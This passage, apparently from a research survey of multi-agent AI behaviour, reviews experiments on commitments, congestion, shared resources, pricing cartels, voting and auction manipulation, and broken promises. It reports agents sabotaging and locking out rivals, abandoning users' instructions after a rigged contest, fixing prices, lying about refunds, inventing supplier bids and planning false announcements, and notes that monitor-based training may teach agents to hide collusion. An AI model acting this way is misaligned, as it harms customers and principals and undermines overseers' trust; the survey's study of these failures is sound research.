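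The researchers then let agents commit for a period, and the software enforced the commitments. In one version, the bank, borrower or project founder paid agents to commit. In a second, it asked them to commit without payment. In a third, the participants formed their own coalition. The table gives the percentage of successful runs.

| Rules | Bank survives | Borrower repays everyone | Project launches |
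|---|---|---|---|
| No commitments | 23 | 17 | 77 |
| Paid commitments | 54 | 51 | 97 |
| Unpaid agreement | 71 | 63 | 86 |
| Participants' own coalition | 74 | 57 | 86 |

Payment was the least effective way to save the bank, partly because the promised money added to the bank's debts. Early commitment seems to matter more. Runs in which agents had committed more than 45% of the funds within three rounds succeeded 82% of the time, compared with 37% when they had committed 10% or less. Agreements and coalitions also gave agents new information about one another, and no version let agents talk without committing, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from the binding promises.

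The results also depended on the model. Groups of DeepSeek agents saved the bank in all five runs without any commitments, while one of the two GPT models failed in all five even with a coalition. But as creditors, the DeepSeek groups failed every time unless they could form a coalition. A principal therefore can't assume that a model that cooperates as a depositor will also cooperate as a creditor.

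### More requests, fewer jobs

Congestion has the same structure as the road fund, except that each party does harm by taking too much. In one of Anthropic's August 2026 experiments, agents managed queues of jobs for a computer system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They wrote background programs that checked for an opening 30 times a second and soon flooded the system. In one run they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs, or about 20,500 requests per accepted job. Anthropic gives figures for only this run, which may be an extreme case.

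If the system picks requests at random, an agent that sends twice as many has nearly twice the chance of getting a job accepted. Once every agent does this, their chances are back where they started and the system has more requests to handle. Copies of one model are especially likely to do this at the same moment, which is a case of the correlated failure discussed in the previous section.

Anthropic suggests a forum where agents could agree on good practice, but says its success would depend on the agents' prompts and on how willing the model is to collaborate. A queue that holds one request per principal wouldn't depend on either, but it would need identity checks to prevent an agent from gaining extra places by using several names.

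### Eighty agents on one program

Joint work creates a subtler kind of congestion. Anthropic asked teams of 10 to 80 agents to build a text-based fantasy game in 12 hours. Each agent had its own virtual computer, and the team shared a forum and a code repository. Agents submitted proposed changes to the shared code, which the team then had to merge into the main version.

Larger teams merged a smaller share of their proposals. The drop was steepest for the two oldest models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. In teams of 80, they opened 876 and 980 proposals but merged few, because the changes often conflicted and agents abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their proposals, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 merged most of its proposals while its agents did substantial work on the same files.

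Newer models clearly merged more code, but instructions made little difference, whether Anthropic told agents to form teams, assigned them roles, or made one agent chief executive. Every team still produced a poor game, whichever model it used, so a higher merge rate shows only that agents got in each other's way less.

Large groups cause fewer problems when agents don't rely on one another's work. Anthropic also had 45 agents search 15 open-source projects for security flaws. Agents running on Mythos Preview found 266. On the same core parts of the code, they used about as much computing per flaw as agents searching separately. Coordination didn't clearly make the search more efficient, but it did no obvious harm.

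### Three agents with incompatible instructions

In another Anthropic experiment, nobody could satisfy every principal. Three copies of a model each had instructions to rewrite the same program in a different programming language, and none knew at first that the others existed. Each run lasted up to four hours, with 120 runs per model. Anthropic sorted the results into four groups:

- **Force:** one agent shut the others out.
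- **Withdrawal:** all but one agent gave up.
- **Truce:** all three agreed on a way to stop.
- **Not settled:** the conflict was still going on at the end.

All the models quickly assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage one another's work. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. With Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce, though in some runs one agent first won by force, then reversed its actions and agreed to a truce. Anthropic found that the more capable Mythos models often locked others out before resolving the conflict, and warns that such models can take forceful action faster.

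The model therefore made a large difference to how these conflicts ended. The experiment doesn't show whether the difference came from general ability or from training aimed at cooperation. Better rules, such as requiring one named person to approve a change of language, could have prevented the conflicts.

A truce isn't necessarily good for every principal. Agents often cleaned up the damage, explained the conflicting instructions and asked a person to decide, which is probably what most principals would want. But in several Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a contest to see which language performed best. The losing agents handed the program to the winner and abandoned their own users' instructions. The agent working in Rust, a language known for speed, had looked for tests that would seem neutral but probably favour Rust.

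Those agents invented a decision rule that none of their principals had approved. If the three firms' agents did this with the warehouse, the toolmaker could lose the south site in a contest it didn't know about. A safer instruction would let an agent stop work and propose a truce, but require its principal's consent before it gives up any goal it was given.

### One agent for everyone, or one each

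*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) compared giving each user a separate agent with having one agent serve everyone, using simulated users and everyday tasks such as sharing a budget or ordering food for a group. Groups did worse with separate agents in all four settings tested. Depending on the model and the setting, the separate agents stalled as teams grew, overrode other users' requests or made unsupported claims about other people.

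The best remedy depended on the task. A team leader and clearly stated priorities helped agents share a budget. For group orders, the software blocked agents from placing an order until they had read their messages, which rescued more failed orders than trying again did.

A single agent is harder to arrange among rivals, because the grocer, the brewer and the toolmaker would each have to reveal their private values to it and trust it not to favour the others. It also matters who can impose a rule. Reid and colleagues distinguish systems that one organisation controls, systems in which several organisations accept common rules, and open environments with no central authority. A company can appoint a leader for its own agents, but independent firms first have to agree on one, and on the open internet there may be nobody with the authority to choose.

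### Draining a reserve that could have lasted

Sharing a resource that renews itself is harder still, because overuse today reduces what is available later. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) gave four agents a shared energy reserve. Each agent had surplus electricity by day and needed power at night. It could store energy privately, contribute to the reserve, draw from it or cut its own demand. Each was told to keep its own supply running. The agents couldn't talk to each other or see what the others had contributed or taken.

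The reserve refilled fastest when it was about half full. As an invented example, suppose a reserve of size $S$, with a capacity of 100, grows each round by

$$0.4\,S\left(1 - \frac{S}{100}\right).$$

When the reserve holds 50 units, it gains 10 per round, but at 20 units it gains only 6.4. Agents can therefore sustain a draw of 8 units per round at 50, but the same draw depletes the reserve at 20, so they have to cut back more the longer they wait.

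The researchers tested a small GPT model, a small Gemini model and Grok 4.3, each in groups of four copies. All three preserved the reserve when the group's demand was no higher than the reserve's maximum renewal rate. When demand exceeded that rate by 10% or 20%, all three overdrew it. In the 20% case, early requests averaged 1.21 times the maximum renewal rate, and the reserve fell below its most productive level within five to seven rounds. The agents later had to use more fallback energy, and the reserve lost some of its capacity.

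Selfishness doesn't explain this failure as it does the road fund's. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that four purely self-interested users would have sustained the reserve if they valued each round's service at 95% of the previous round's. The language models instead behaved as if they cared much less about the future, although their instructions were to keep their supply running. Binding promises may therefore be unnecessary if agents can plan better.

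Some earlier work supports this. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) summarises GovSim, a 2024 set of simulations with fisheries, pastures and pollution in which few models sustained the resource. Most failures came from poor reasoning about long-term effects. The review also describes another study in which agents did better when they explicitly considered future consequences. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) cites GovSim as evidence that communication can also reduce overuse, but raises the question of whether agents would use it to deceive one another. The energy experiment tested neither remedy. Another option is a fixed quota for each agent, which would work even if agents planned badly.

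### A town where prices hardly move

Prices are the usual way to ration something scarce without a joint agreement. If a queue or a reserve fills up, the price rises and some users wait. This works only if someone adjusts the price and others respond to it.

*But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun, 2026) describes a simulation of 100 agents in a town based on Pokhara, Nepal. The agents worked, shopped and ran some of the town's 762 businesses, and owners could set prices and pay wages. The table compares two-week runs that had few tourists with runs that had 12 times as many arrivals.

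| Measure | Many tourists compared with few |
|---|---|
| Business revenue | 4.62 times as high |
| Businesses that made any sales | 1.50 times as many |
| Revenue per active business | 3.07 times as high |
| Total wages | 1.03 times as high (could be chance) |
| Menu items that ever changed price | About 0.3% in both |

Wages fell from 90% of revenue to 20%. Money given directly to agents hardly circulated either. When the researchers gave 20 randomly chosen agents 5,000 rupees each, the agents still held 97% of it about 13 simulated days later. The researchers estimated that the agents spent 3% to 4% of the windfall, compared with a typical 20% to 50% for human households.

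The business owners kept the extra revenue and apparently still found workers, so it would be too strong to say they failed. The result is also partly due to the town's design, because menus started with fixed prices and agents changed a price only about 18 times in some 28,000 actions per run. The researchers suggest reminding owners that they can raise wages but didn't test this, so nobody knows whether better instructions would be enough.

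When Regmi and colleagues replaced Qwen3.8-27B with gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, every outcome they measured changed, and median wealth fell by 23%. Removing the agents' memory had no detectable economic effect, but that comparison used only six pairs of runs.

Congestion also occurred in the town, as it had in the job queue. Between 95% and 97% of invitations to talk failed, mostly because the software limited how many conversations an agent could join. In one run, agents received a clear error message about this limit 3,894 times, yet they showed no measurable shift away from sending invitations. This happened with both models. A limit can protect a shared system from overload, but agents may still waste much of their effort on attempts that it blocks.

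## Collusion at the expense of outsiders

When firms cooperate to repair an access road, nobody loses. When they cooperate on prices, their customers do. Suppose the grocer, the brewer and the toolmaker use their vans to deliver parcels for local shops. Each delivery costs a firm €10. The shops always choose the cheapest firm, and at a price of $p$ they order $300 - 10p$ deliveries a day. If the firms compete, the price falls to about €10. If their agents agree on €20, the price that earns the three firms the most in total, the daily figures change as follows:

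| | Price €10 | Price €20 |
|---|---|---|
| Deliveries | 200 | 100 |
| Firms' combined profit | €0 | €1,000 |
| Shops' gain (what deliveries are worth to them, minus the price) | €2,000 | €500 |
| Total | €2,000 | €1,500 |

The firms gain €1,000 and the shops lose €1,500. The €500 difference is the value lost on the 100 deliveries that shops would have bought at cost but no longer buy.

This result is perfect for the negotiators, since all three agents accepted, every firm did better than it would have without a deal, and no other price would have earned them more in total. The cartel can also be a stable coalition, because the core depends only on the members' payoffs. An evaluator would notice the harm to the shops only by including them in the calculation.

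### When the threat of a price war is enough

Each firm is tempted to cheat because it could charge €19.99 and take nearly the whole €1,000 a day instead of its €333. The other two can deter this by threatening to charge €10 from then on, which would leave nobody any profit.

Suppose $n$ equal sellers share a monopoly profit of $\pi$ per round, and let $\delta$ be the discount factor per round, as in the bargaining models. A seller that keeps to the agreement gets $\pi/n$ in every round, which is worth $\pi/(n(1-\delta))$ in total. A seller that undercuts gets about $\pi$ once and nothing afterwards. Keeping to the agreement is at least as good if

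$$\frac{\pi}{n(1-\delta)} \geq \pi, \quad \text{or} \quad \delta \geq 1 - \frac{1}{n}.$$

The minimum is 0.50 for two sellers, 0.67 for three and 0.875 for eight. Collusion should get harder as the number of sellers grows, because each has a smaller share to protect and more to gain by cheating.

This gives little protection against software that changes prices often, because $\delta$ depends on the length of a round. If a firm values profit a year from now at 90% of profit today, and its agent resets the price daily, then $\delta$ is $0.9^{1/365}$, or about 0.9997, and the condition holds even with 3,000 sellers.

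In practice, agreeing on a price, detecting cheating and dealing with newcomers are bigger obstacles for the sellers. If they all know which round is the last, each has reason to cheat in it. The threat of a later price war then can't deter cheating in the round before, and by the same logic the agreement unravels back to the first round. The condition also shows only that collusion can last, not that it will start, because charging €10 in every round is an equilibrium too. Agents that can write to one another can easily start colluding by proposing a price.

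### Price floors by the third round

In August 2026, Anthropic reported on pricing games among three to eight agents. All sold the same product, paid a wholesale price of 10 and tried to maximise their own profit. When they had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately. In the first round, one agent wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to coordinate which seller would cover which niche. By round 3, the agents had explicitly agreed on price floors.

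When Anthropic removed all direct communication, the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny because they could see them on a public listings board. Anthropic counts this as collusion too, but matching alone is weak evidence because sellers with equal costs also end up at the same price when they compete. A shared price of 10.01 would be a very good deal for buyers, unlike a shared price of 15. Anthropic doesn't give the price levels, the models it used or the number of runs.

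The agreed floors don't contradict the theory, since patient sellers can meet the condition even in a group of eight. But they do make it less reassuring that a market has many sellers. Anthropic doesn't report whether the agents kept to their floors, and its account leaves out several conditions that could make collusion harder:

- **Mixed models.** In another Anthropic experiment, 18 of 30 copies of one model gave a code branch exactly the same name. Such similarity may help copies find a common price, but it can also break an agreement. In a repeated game where each agent could cooperate or defect, the agents all defected at the same time and lowered their own rewards.
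- **New sellers.** A newcomer has no share of the cartel's profit to lose, so it can undercut the floor. The others must then cut their prices or offer it a share. Going from three sellers to four raises the minimum $\delta$ from 0.67 to 0.75.
- **Unequal costs.** A seller with a cost of 8 could charge 9.99 and still make a profit while its rivals, with costs of 10, could not match it without a loss. It has little to fear from a price war.

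### Collusion in four runs out of 15

In *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested a similar market with three sellers, a cost of 10 and ten rounds. In each round, every seller posted a price and could send the others a public message. The seller with the lowest price made the sale, and sellers that tied split the profit. The instructions never mentioned coordination. The researchers counted a run as collusion if prices rose over the ten rounds or stayed at 15 or more.

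This happened in one of five runs with basic instructions, in none when the researchers added advice to value long-term returns, and in three when they also gave the sellers a patient personality. Huang and colleagues suggest that such personalities make collusion more likely. This fits the theory, because a patient seller has a higher $\delta$. But with five runs of each kind, the difference between none and three could easily be chance.

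The researchers call this tacit collusion, but the sellers could discuss prices openly, so some of it may have been explicit. Their definition also requires that cheating be unprofitable because the other sellers would respond, but they tested only prices. They would therefore also count a run in which three sellers raised their prices for unrelated reasons.

In another of their experiments, the outsider was one of the participants. Three agents, A, B and C, each needed ten hours on the same computer, split into a six-hour stage and a four-hour stage. Only 20 cheap hours were available, and the agents couldn't afford to finish at the higher price. An agent that completed a stage could move one other agent to the front of the queue. In four of six trials, A used this power after its first stage, each time to move C ahead of B, who was next in line. C often moved A to the front in return. When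 the move was free, A and C tended to use up all the cheap hours, and B didn't finish.

The alliance excluded B, but the set-up left little room for a better result. If the agents had kept to the original queue, all three would have finished the first stage after 18 hours, and none could have completed the second. The alliance completed two jobs instead of none, while B lost the $500 reward it would have earned for its first stage. A rule against such alliances would protect B but prevent both jobs from being finished.

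Collusion can happen without a market or a queue. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson classifies the July 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face as unsanctioned coordination among OpenAI agents that were meant to work separately.

### Cartels among vending machines

In Vending-Bench Arena, a longer simulation run by the AI safety testing company Andon Labs, several agents operate competing vending machines at the same location and can email one another. Futurism reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 formed a cartel there. Andon Labs also found price cartels with Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, along with lies about refunds and attempts to control a competitor's prices through its supplies.

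Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next model, Opus 4.8, offers a partial explanation. Opus 4.7's training had focused on business skills and resisting hostile agents, and Anthropic found that this "inadvertently contributed to misaligned behavior including dishonesty". The document doesn't mention cartels by name, so it is an inference that the same training caused the price-fixing.

Anthropic removed this training for Opus 4.8, and the model became a worse trader. The table shows its average balance after a year in the single-seller version of the simulation, where it starts with $500.

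| Reasoning effort | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| High | $7,971 | $5,787 |
| Maximum | $10,937 | $2,992 |

Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) adds that Opus 4.8 sent about 30 times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7, which bargained suppliers down to about half the price Opus 4.8 accepted. The missing training probably doesn't explain the whole loss. At maximum effort, Opus 4.8 wrote about five times as much reasoning as Opus 4.7, and Andon Labs suspects this made it run out of memory more often and forget more.

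Opus 4.8 stopped lying about refunds and trying to control competitors. It fixed prices less often but didn't stop, so Anderson's claim that the bad behaviours disappeared with the training is too strong. In one run, Opus 4.8 considered whether another agent might report it for collusion, decided that the rules didn't forbid coordination, and raised its main drink prices by about 34%. It also often threatened a price war against agents that cut their prices, which is the threat the theory relies on. When it did refuse to collude, the reason seemed to be the risk of punishment more than any objection to collusion itself.

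Anthropic's next model, Fable 5, formed cartels in nine of 12 runs of other business simulations, compared with four of 12 for Opus 4.8, according to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026). In five Arena runs with both models and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, only Fable 5 proposed collusion. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals and GPT-5.5 never did. Fable 5 still finished behind both of the others. These samples are small.

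Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a July 2026 run in which Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 managed competing machines and emailed one another under pseudonyms. The models came from three developers but still coordinated prices, so mixing models doesn't prevent collusion. Sol proposed the minimum price, although OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had refused every such offer the month before. Buyers of agents therefore can't assume that a developer's next model will behave like its last one.

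The agents paid $1.50 per bottle and agreed to charge at least $2.15, but Sol then cheated by immediately charging $2.14 (Reece 2026, quoting TechCrunch). Suppose the three machines sell 300 bottles a day between them and every customer picks the cheapest. Keeping the agreement would earn Sol $65 a day. Cheating would earn it $192 on the first day. If a price war then wiped out its profit, Sol would have earned more by the third day by keeping the agreement.

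The customers gained almost nothing from the betrayal itself, because $2.14 is still 43% above the wholesale price. They benefit only if the other cartel members respond by cutting prices further, so a cartel that keeps breaking down can still be expensive for customers.

Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that the model invented supplier bids in the simulation, but cautions that this doesn't prove it would do the same in a live business. Andon Labs found that earlier Claude models often recognized the simulation and used it to excuse what they did. They might behave better with real customers, but they might also find another excuse. Fable 5 wrote that price-fixing was unethical and illegal "even in a simulation", but later in the same run it considered presenting price-fixing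 as "market stabilization".

### What competition law forbids

Collusion is explicit when sellers communicate and agree, and tacit when each keeps its price high only because it has seen how the others respond to price cuts. Customers pay the same €20 either way, but the legal difference is large.

In the United States, a firm violates Section 1 of the Sherman Act only if it enters an agreement. Courts treat price-fixing agreements among competitors as illegal in themselves, whether or not they raised prices, and prosecutors can bring criminal charges. A firm that independently matches its rivals' prices doesn't violate Section 1. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union also covers "concerted practices", in which competitors knowingly cooperate without a full agreement. Telling a rival about future prices can be enough to violate it, but EU law still lets a firm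 adapt to what it sees its rivals do.

If Anthropic's agents had been selling for real companies, the price floors they agreed on in private would have been explicit collusion. Matching prices from a public board would probably have been lawful. The public messages in Huang's market fall between the two, and a European competition authority might object to them even without a clear agreement.

A principal can't escape liability by blaming its software. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors compare a pricing algorithm to an employee working under the firm's direction, and say the firm is liable for illegal pricing by either. It is less clear when messages between two agents count as an agreement between their firms if nobody at either firm knew about the messages.

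Newer rules focus on software that competitors share. A California law in force since January 2026 covers pricing algorithms that two or more firms use and that draw on competitors' data. It forbids using them as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and it forbids pressuring another firm to adopt the price they recommend. Agents that run on the same language model and read one another's prices might fit the definition, but tacit price-matching would involve neither the agreement nor the pressure that a violation requires.

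### What each remedy costs

The simplest remedy is to stop pricing agents from writing to one another. In Anthropic's games, this ended the explicit agreements but not the price-matching. The three firms still have to discuss their warehouse, so they could use one agent to handle the lease and another, without access to those messages, to set delivery prices. The drawback is that the pricing agents also can't arrange to share half-empty vans, which might have made deliveries cheaper for the shops. A person would have to approve and pass on such plans.

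Using different models for different sellers can make a cartel less likely to succeed, because one seller that refuses to join can ruin it when customers always pick the cheapest. Suppose each model has a 20% chance of being one that refuses. If all the sellers use the same model, the chance of a refusal stays at 20% however many sellers there are. If they use different models that refuse independently of one another, the chance that at least one refuses is 49% with three sellers and 83% with eight. In the July Arena run, all three still agreed to join. Different models may also misunderstand one another more often in legitimate joint work, and each needs its own testing. In an open market, nobody can assign models to competing firms.

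**Delayed or coarser prices.** Sellers can't punish a price cut until they notice it. If that takes $T$ rounds, a cheater collects the whole monopoly profit for $T$ rounds, and the condition becomes

$$\delta^{T} \geq 1 - \frac{1}{n}.$$

With three sellers, a delay of four rounds raises the minimum $\delta$ from 0.67 to 0.90. But for the patient firm with daily prices, the delay would have to last almost four years to prevent collusion, and rivals would notice the cheating as soon as their sales collapsed. Delay may work better against language models, which acted in the energy-reserve experiment as if future rewards mattered little.

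The US Justice Department used both delay and coarser data in its proposed November 2025 settlement with RealPage, whose software recommends apartment rents. RealPage could train its models on private rental data only if the data were at least 12 months old, and could not use models that estimate local effects for areas smaller than a state. Those limits apply to confidential data. Hiding public prices would do much more harm, because buyers need current prices to find the cheapest firm, and a firm gains little by cutting a price that nobody can see. A website could show prices only to buyers, but a competitor's agent could pose as a buyer.

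Telling agents not to collude is easy, but Huang and colleagues found across their experiments that these warnings were often not enough when agents could still gain by exploiting others. Changing the training seems to have helped with Opus 4.8, but also to have made it somewhat worse at bargaining and spotting fraud. Anthropic says it is now working on training that improves business skills while keeping the model honest.

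A second model could read the messages and flag suspicious ones. Anderson recommends choosing monitors from a different model family, so that they don't share the agents' failures. Anderson also warns against relying on a monitor to penalise collusion during training. If collusion still earns high rewards, the agents may learn to hide it. A strict monitor would also flag innocent messages, such as a discussion of how to split the warehouse rent.

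**Outcome tests.** An evaluator can ignore the messages and look at what customers pay. If $p_c$ is the competitive price and $p_m$ the monopoly price, the measure

$$\frac{p - p_c}{p_m - p_c}$$

is 0 under full competition and 1 under a perfect cartel. Deliveries at €15 would score 0.5, whether the agents had agreed on the price or drifted to it. This catches tacit collusion and leaves agents free to coordinate on everything else, which makes it a natural part of any test before deployment.

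The benchmark is difficult to set because it changes with the firms' costs. If fuel raises the cost of a delivery from €10 to €14 and the firms charge €14, they make no profit, but a test using the old figures would score them at 0.4. In a live market, outsiders rarely know the firms' costs or what price a monopolist would choose, so the measure works best in a simulation.

There, an evaluator can also change the firms' costs and see how the price responds. If a delivery costs the firms €4 less, competing firms will lower the price they charge shops by the full €4. With the demand assumed here, a cartel that charges the monopoly price will lower it by only €2.

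## Manipulation by one of the parties

A cartel needs several members, but a party can also cheat alone. Unlike the saboteurs in earlier sections, such a party usually wants a deal, but on better terms than it would get by being honest. It may control the order of the votes, but most parties control only the preferences they state, the number of names they use and the messages they send. In the worst case, a party also gains control of the instructions that another party's agent follows.

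### A false ranking that changes the winner

Suppose the three firms need a company to guard the warehouse and have four candidates, A to D. Each firm's agent ranks all four. First place earns 3 points, second place 2, third place 1 and last place 0, and the candidate with the most points wins.

| Agent | Ranking |
|---|---|
| Grocer's | A, B, C, D |
| Brewer's | A, B, D, C |
| Toolmaker's, honest | B, A, C, D |
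| Toolmaker's, false | B, C, D, A |

If the toolmaker's agent is honest, A beats B by 8 points to 7. If it moves A to the bottom of its list, A drops to 6 points and B wins with 7.

A different points system wouldn't solve the problem. In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved a theorem about rules that pick one winner from voters' rankings without using chance. When at least three options can win and voters may rank them in any order, every such rule either always gives the same voter its way or sometimes lets a voter get a better result by misstating its ranking.

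The liar still has to know roughly how the others will vote. If the grocer's agent had ranked the candidates A, C, B, D and the brewer's C, A, B, D, an honest vote would have elected A, but the toolmaker's lie would have elected C, which the toolmaker likes less. Conitzer and Yokoo (2010), in *Using Mechanism Design to Prevent False-Name Manipulations*, describe the same danger in an auction, where a bidder who values an item at $100 bids only $70 because she expects to win anyway, but she may be wrong.

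Keeping rankings secret until everyone has voted makes lying riskier, but agents can often guess one another's preferences, as GPT-4 did in the six-party game described earlier.

A designer can also make honesty the best choice by giving up one of the theorem's conditions. With only two options, a majority vote gives nobody a reason to lie. Honesty can also be the best choice when picking a date, if each party prefers dates closer to its ideal. Suppose the firms' ideal opening months are March, May and September, and the rule picks the middle one. The toolmaker, which wants September, gets May even if its agent asks for December, and asking for April would move the opening further from September. The rule doesn't work for packages of site, month and rents, because they can't be put in a single order with a middle one. Picking a party at random and choosing its top-ranked option makes honesty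 safe for any set of options, but the result may suit only that party.

### Why unanimous deals fail in large groups

Requiring everyone's consent protects each party from a bad deal, but it also lets a party demand more by exaggerating its losses from the deal. Mailath and Postlewaite (1990), in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, studied proposals that need every agent's consent, where each agent privately knows how much the proposal is worth to it and these values are independent. They proved that, under very mild conditions, the probability of agreeing to a worthwhile proposal approaches zero as the number of agents grows. This can happen even when everyone knows that the proposal is efficient.

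Suppose the firms want to deliver at night and need every neighbour's consent. They can afford to pay €7,000 a year per neighbour. The noise costs each neighbour either €2,000 or €10,000 a year, with equal probability, and only the neighbour knows which.

With one neighbour, the firms can offer 7. A neighbour with a cost of 2 accepts and one with a cost of 10 refuses, which is the right outcome in both cases. With 50 neighbours, someone with a cost of 2 can claim 10 with almost no risk that this one claim will stop the deal. To make honesty worthwhile, the firms would have to pay that neighbour nearly 10 for reporting a cost of 2. They can't afford to pay everyone 10, although the average cost is only 6.

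The table shows how often night deliveries would be worth more than they cost, and how often the parties could reach such a deal under the best possible voluntary scheme.

| Neighbours | Deal would be worthwhile | Best scheme reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 75% | 67% |
| 5 | 81% | 50% |
| 10 | 83% | 27% |
| 20 | 87% | 11% |
| 50 | 97% | 0.9% |

More capable agents wouldn't raise the figures in the last column, because the calculation already assumes that everyone plays as well as possible. Better information would raise them. For example, if an engineer can measure the noise in each bedroom, a neighbour with a cost of 2 can't credibly claim a cost of 10. The firms could also ask for the consent of most neighbours instead of all, but then some with a cost of 10 may have to accept less than that, as the toolmaker did when two votes out of three were enough.

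### One bidder under two names

Payments can make it best for each party to report its preferences honestly, as long as each party uses only one name. In a Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) auction, bidders state what each combination of items is worth to them. The auctioneer assigns the items to maximize the total stated value, and each winner pays the amount of value the other bidders lose because it took part.

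Suppose the landlord auctions two loading bays, A and B. The toolmaker values each bay at 6 and the pair at 12. The grocer has no use for a single bay and values the pair at 8. The toolmaker wins both bays in each of the following cases.

| How the toolmaker bids | What it pays |
|---|---|
| One name, 6 for each bay | 8 |
| Two names, each bidding 6 for a different bay | 2 + 2 = 4 |
| Two names, each bidding 8 for a different bay | 0 |

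If the toolmaker bids under one name, it pays 8 because the grocer would have gained 8 in its absence. If it bids under two names, the auctioneer separately calculates the loss each name causes the other bidders. Without the first name, the grocer would win the pair and the other bidders would get a total of 8. With the first name present, they get 6, the value of the second name's bay. The first name therefore pays the difference of 2, and so does the second.

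The manipulation in the last row is worse because it would work even if each bay were worth only 3 to the toolmaker. The toolmaker would then get a pair of bays for free, even though the grocer values the pair more highly.

This example comes from *The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions* by Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara (2002), which used the numbers 7 and 7 against 12. They also proved that no auction of item combinations can both make bidding honestly under one name every bidder's best choice and always give the items to those who value them most. Auctions that resist false names can be wasteful. *VCG Under False-name Attacks* (2019) cites a result that, under reasonable conditions, such auctions achieve, in the worst case, at most $2/(m+1)$ of the best possible total value for $m$ items, which is two-thirds for two items and a fifth for nine.

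Bidding under extra names doesn't always help. If the grocer valued either bay at 5 and had no use for a second, the toolmaker would pay 5 in total for both bays under one name, but 5 for each, or 10 in total, under two. Yokoo and colleagues show that false names can't help in a VCG auction when the items are substitutes, as the bays are here. They become useful when a rival needs a complete set.

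A party can also get a larger share of the gains from a deal by posing as several parties. If a deal worth 100 needs both the grocer and the brewer, the Shapley value gives each of them 50. If the grocer enters as two companies, both essential to the deal, each of the three apparent parties gets 33.3, so the grocer collects 66.7.

An identity check therefore has to show that the names belong to different principals, not just that each name is real. The toolmaker could register two companies, and both would pass a search of the company register, so the check has to cover who owns and controls each company. To reduce the work, Conitzer's *Limited Verification of Identities to Induce False-Name-Proofness* proposes looking at the bids first, then checking only whether certain groups of them came from different agents. If they didn't, the organiser discards some of those bids. In the loading-bay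 auction, the organiser would need to compare only the two winners.

Even so, Conitzer and Yokoo expect organisations that want many users to avoid checks that put people off, and Reid and colleagues list standards for agent identity among the gaps that researchers and standards bodies still have to fill. Even a perfect check would not stop two separate firms from colluding to place the same pair of bids, though this is harder to arrange than a second email address because each firm has to trust the other.

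### Promises that agents plan to break

A party can bluff about its reservation value even when everyone knows who it is. The grocer's agent could say the grocer needs at least 50 from the warehouse when it really needs only 20, and nobody else could check. High opening demands may work well on language models. In the two-party tests in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, opening offers influenced the bargaining more than strategic planning over several turns did.

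Promises are easier to test, because a researcher can compare them with what the agent does next. In *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), groups of five agents wrote their own promises while playing six games for ten rounds each. In every round, each agent wrote a private plan, told the group what it would do, saw the others' announcements and then acted. Announcements weren't binding.

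How often an agent broke its word depended heavily on the game. In groups where all five agents ran on the same model, Claude Opus 4.6 broke none of its promises in one game and 61.9% in another. Llama 4 Maverick ranged from 10.2% to 98.6%. In the games where agents broke the most promises, more than 90% of the broken ones matched a private plan to announce one action and take another. (The plan is also generated text, so it may not reveal what actually caused the choice.)

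A broken promise doesn't always hurt the other parties. In one game, five diners split a restaurant bill equally and each orders a cheap or an expensive meal. GPT-5.2 and Llama agents both broke their promises more than 96% of the time. The GPT agents promised cheap meals but ordered expensive ones and earned 2.00 points each, while the Llama agents announced expensive meals but ordered cheap ones and earned 2.99. An evaluator who counted only broken promises would rate the two groups about equally bad.

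In some games, agents broke fewer promises as they gained experience. Claude agents broke every promise in the first round of the restaurant game, but only 6% in the second and between 12% and 28% after that. In a game where one agent must take a loss for the whole group, GPT-5.2's rate of broken promises rose from 10% to over a third, apparently because it learned that others would volunteer.

Groups with mixed models are closer to a real negotiation, where each principal chooses its own agent. Shi and colleagues found that some models treated announcements as commitments and others treated them as empty talk. The resulting differences in earnings appeared in the first round and lasted through all ten, so an agent that trusts others' announcements may keep earning less than one that doesn't.

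An earlier study by some of the same researchers, *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, found that models broke 56.6% of the promises assigned to them, with almost no difference between groups of three and groups of five. Most of the time, the models' reasoning showed no awareness of breaking a promise. These models didn't write the promises themselves, so they had no opportunity to plan around them, which may explain why the newer study found planned deception. Either way, a monitor that searches an agent's reasoning for words such as "lie" would miss many broken promises.

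All the announcements in both experiments were public, so the experiments can't show how often agents would promise March to one party and September to another, or invent support from someone who isn't in the conversation. When a majority decides, a false claim of support can succeed even if the agent hearing it thinks it is probably false. Suppose the toolmaker expects to net 50 if it keeps negotiating. The grocer's agent offers it only 25 and falsely adds that the brewer is ready to sign the north deal, which would leave the toolmaker at −30. If the toolmaker's agent believes the claim with probability $p$, refusing is worth $50(1-p) - 30p$, or $50 - 80p$, so it should accept 25 once $p$ exceeds 31%.

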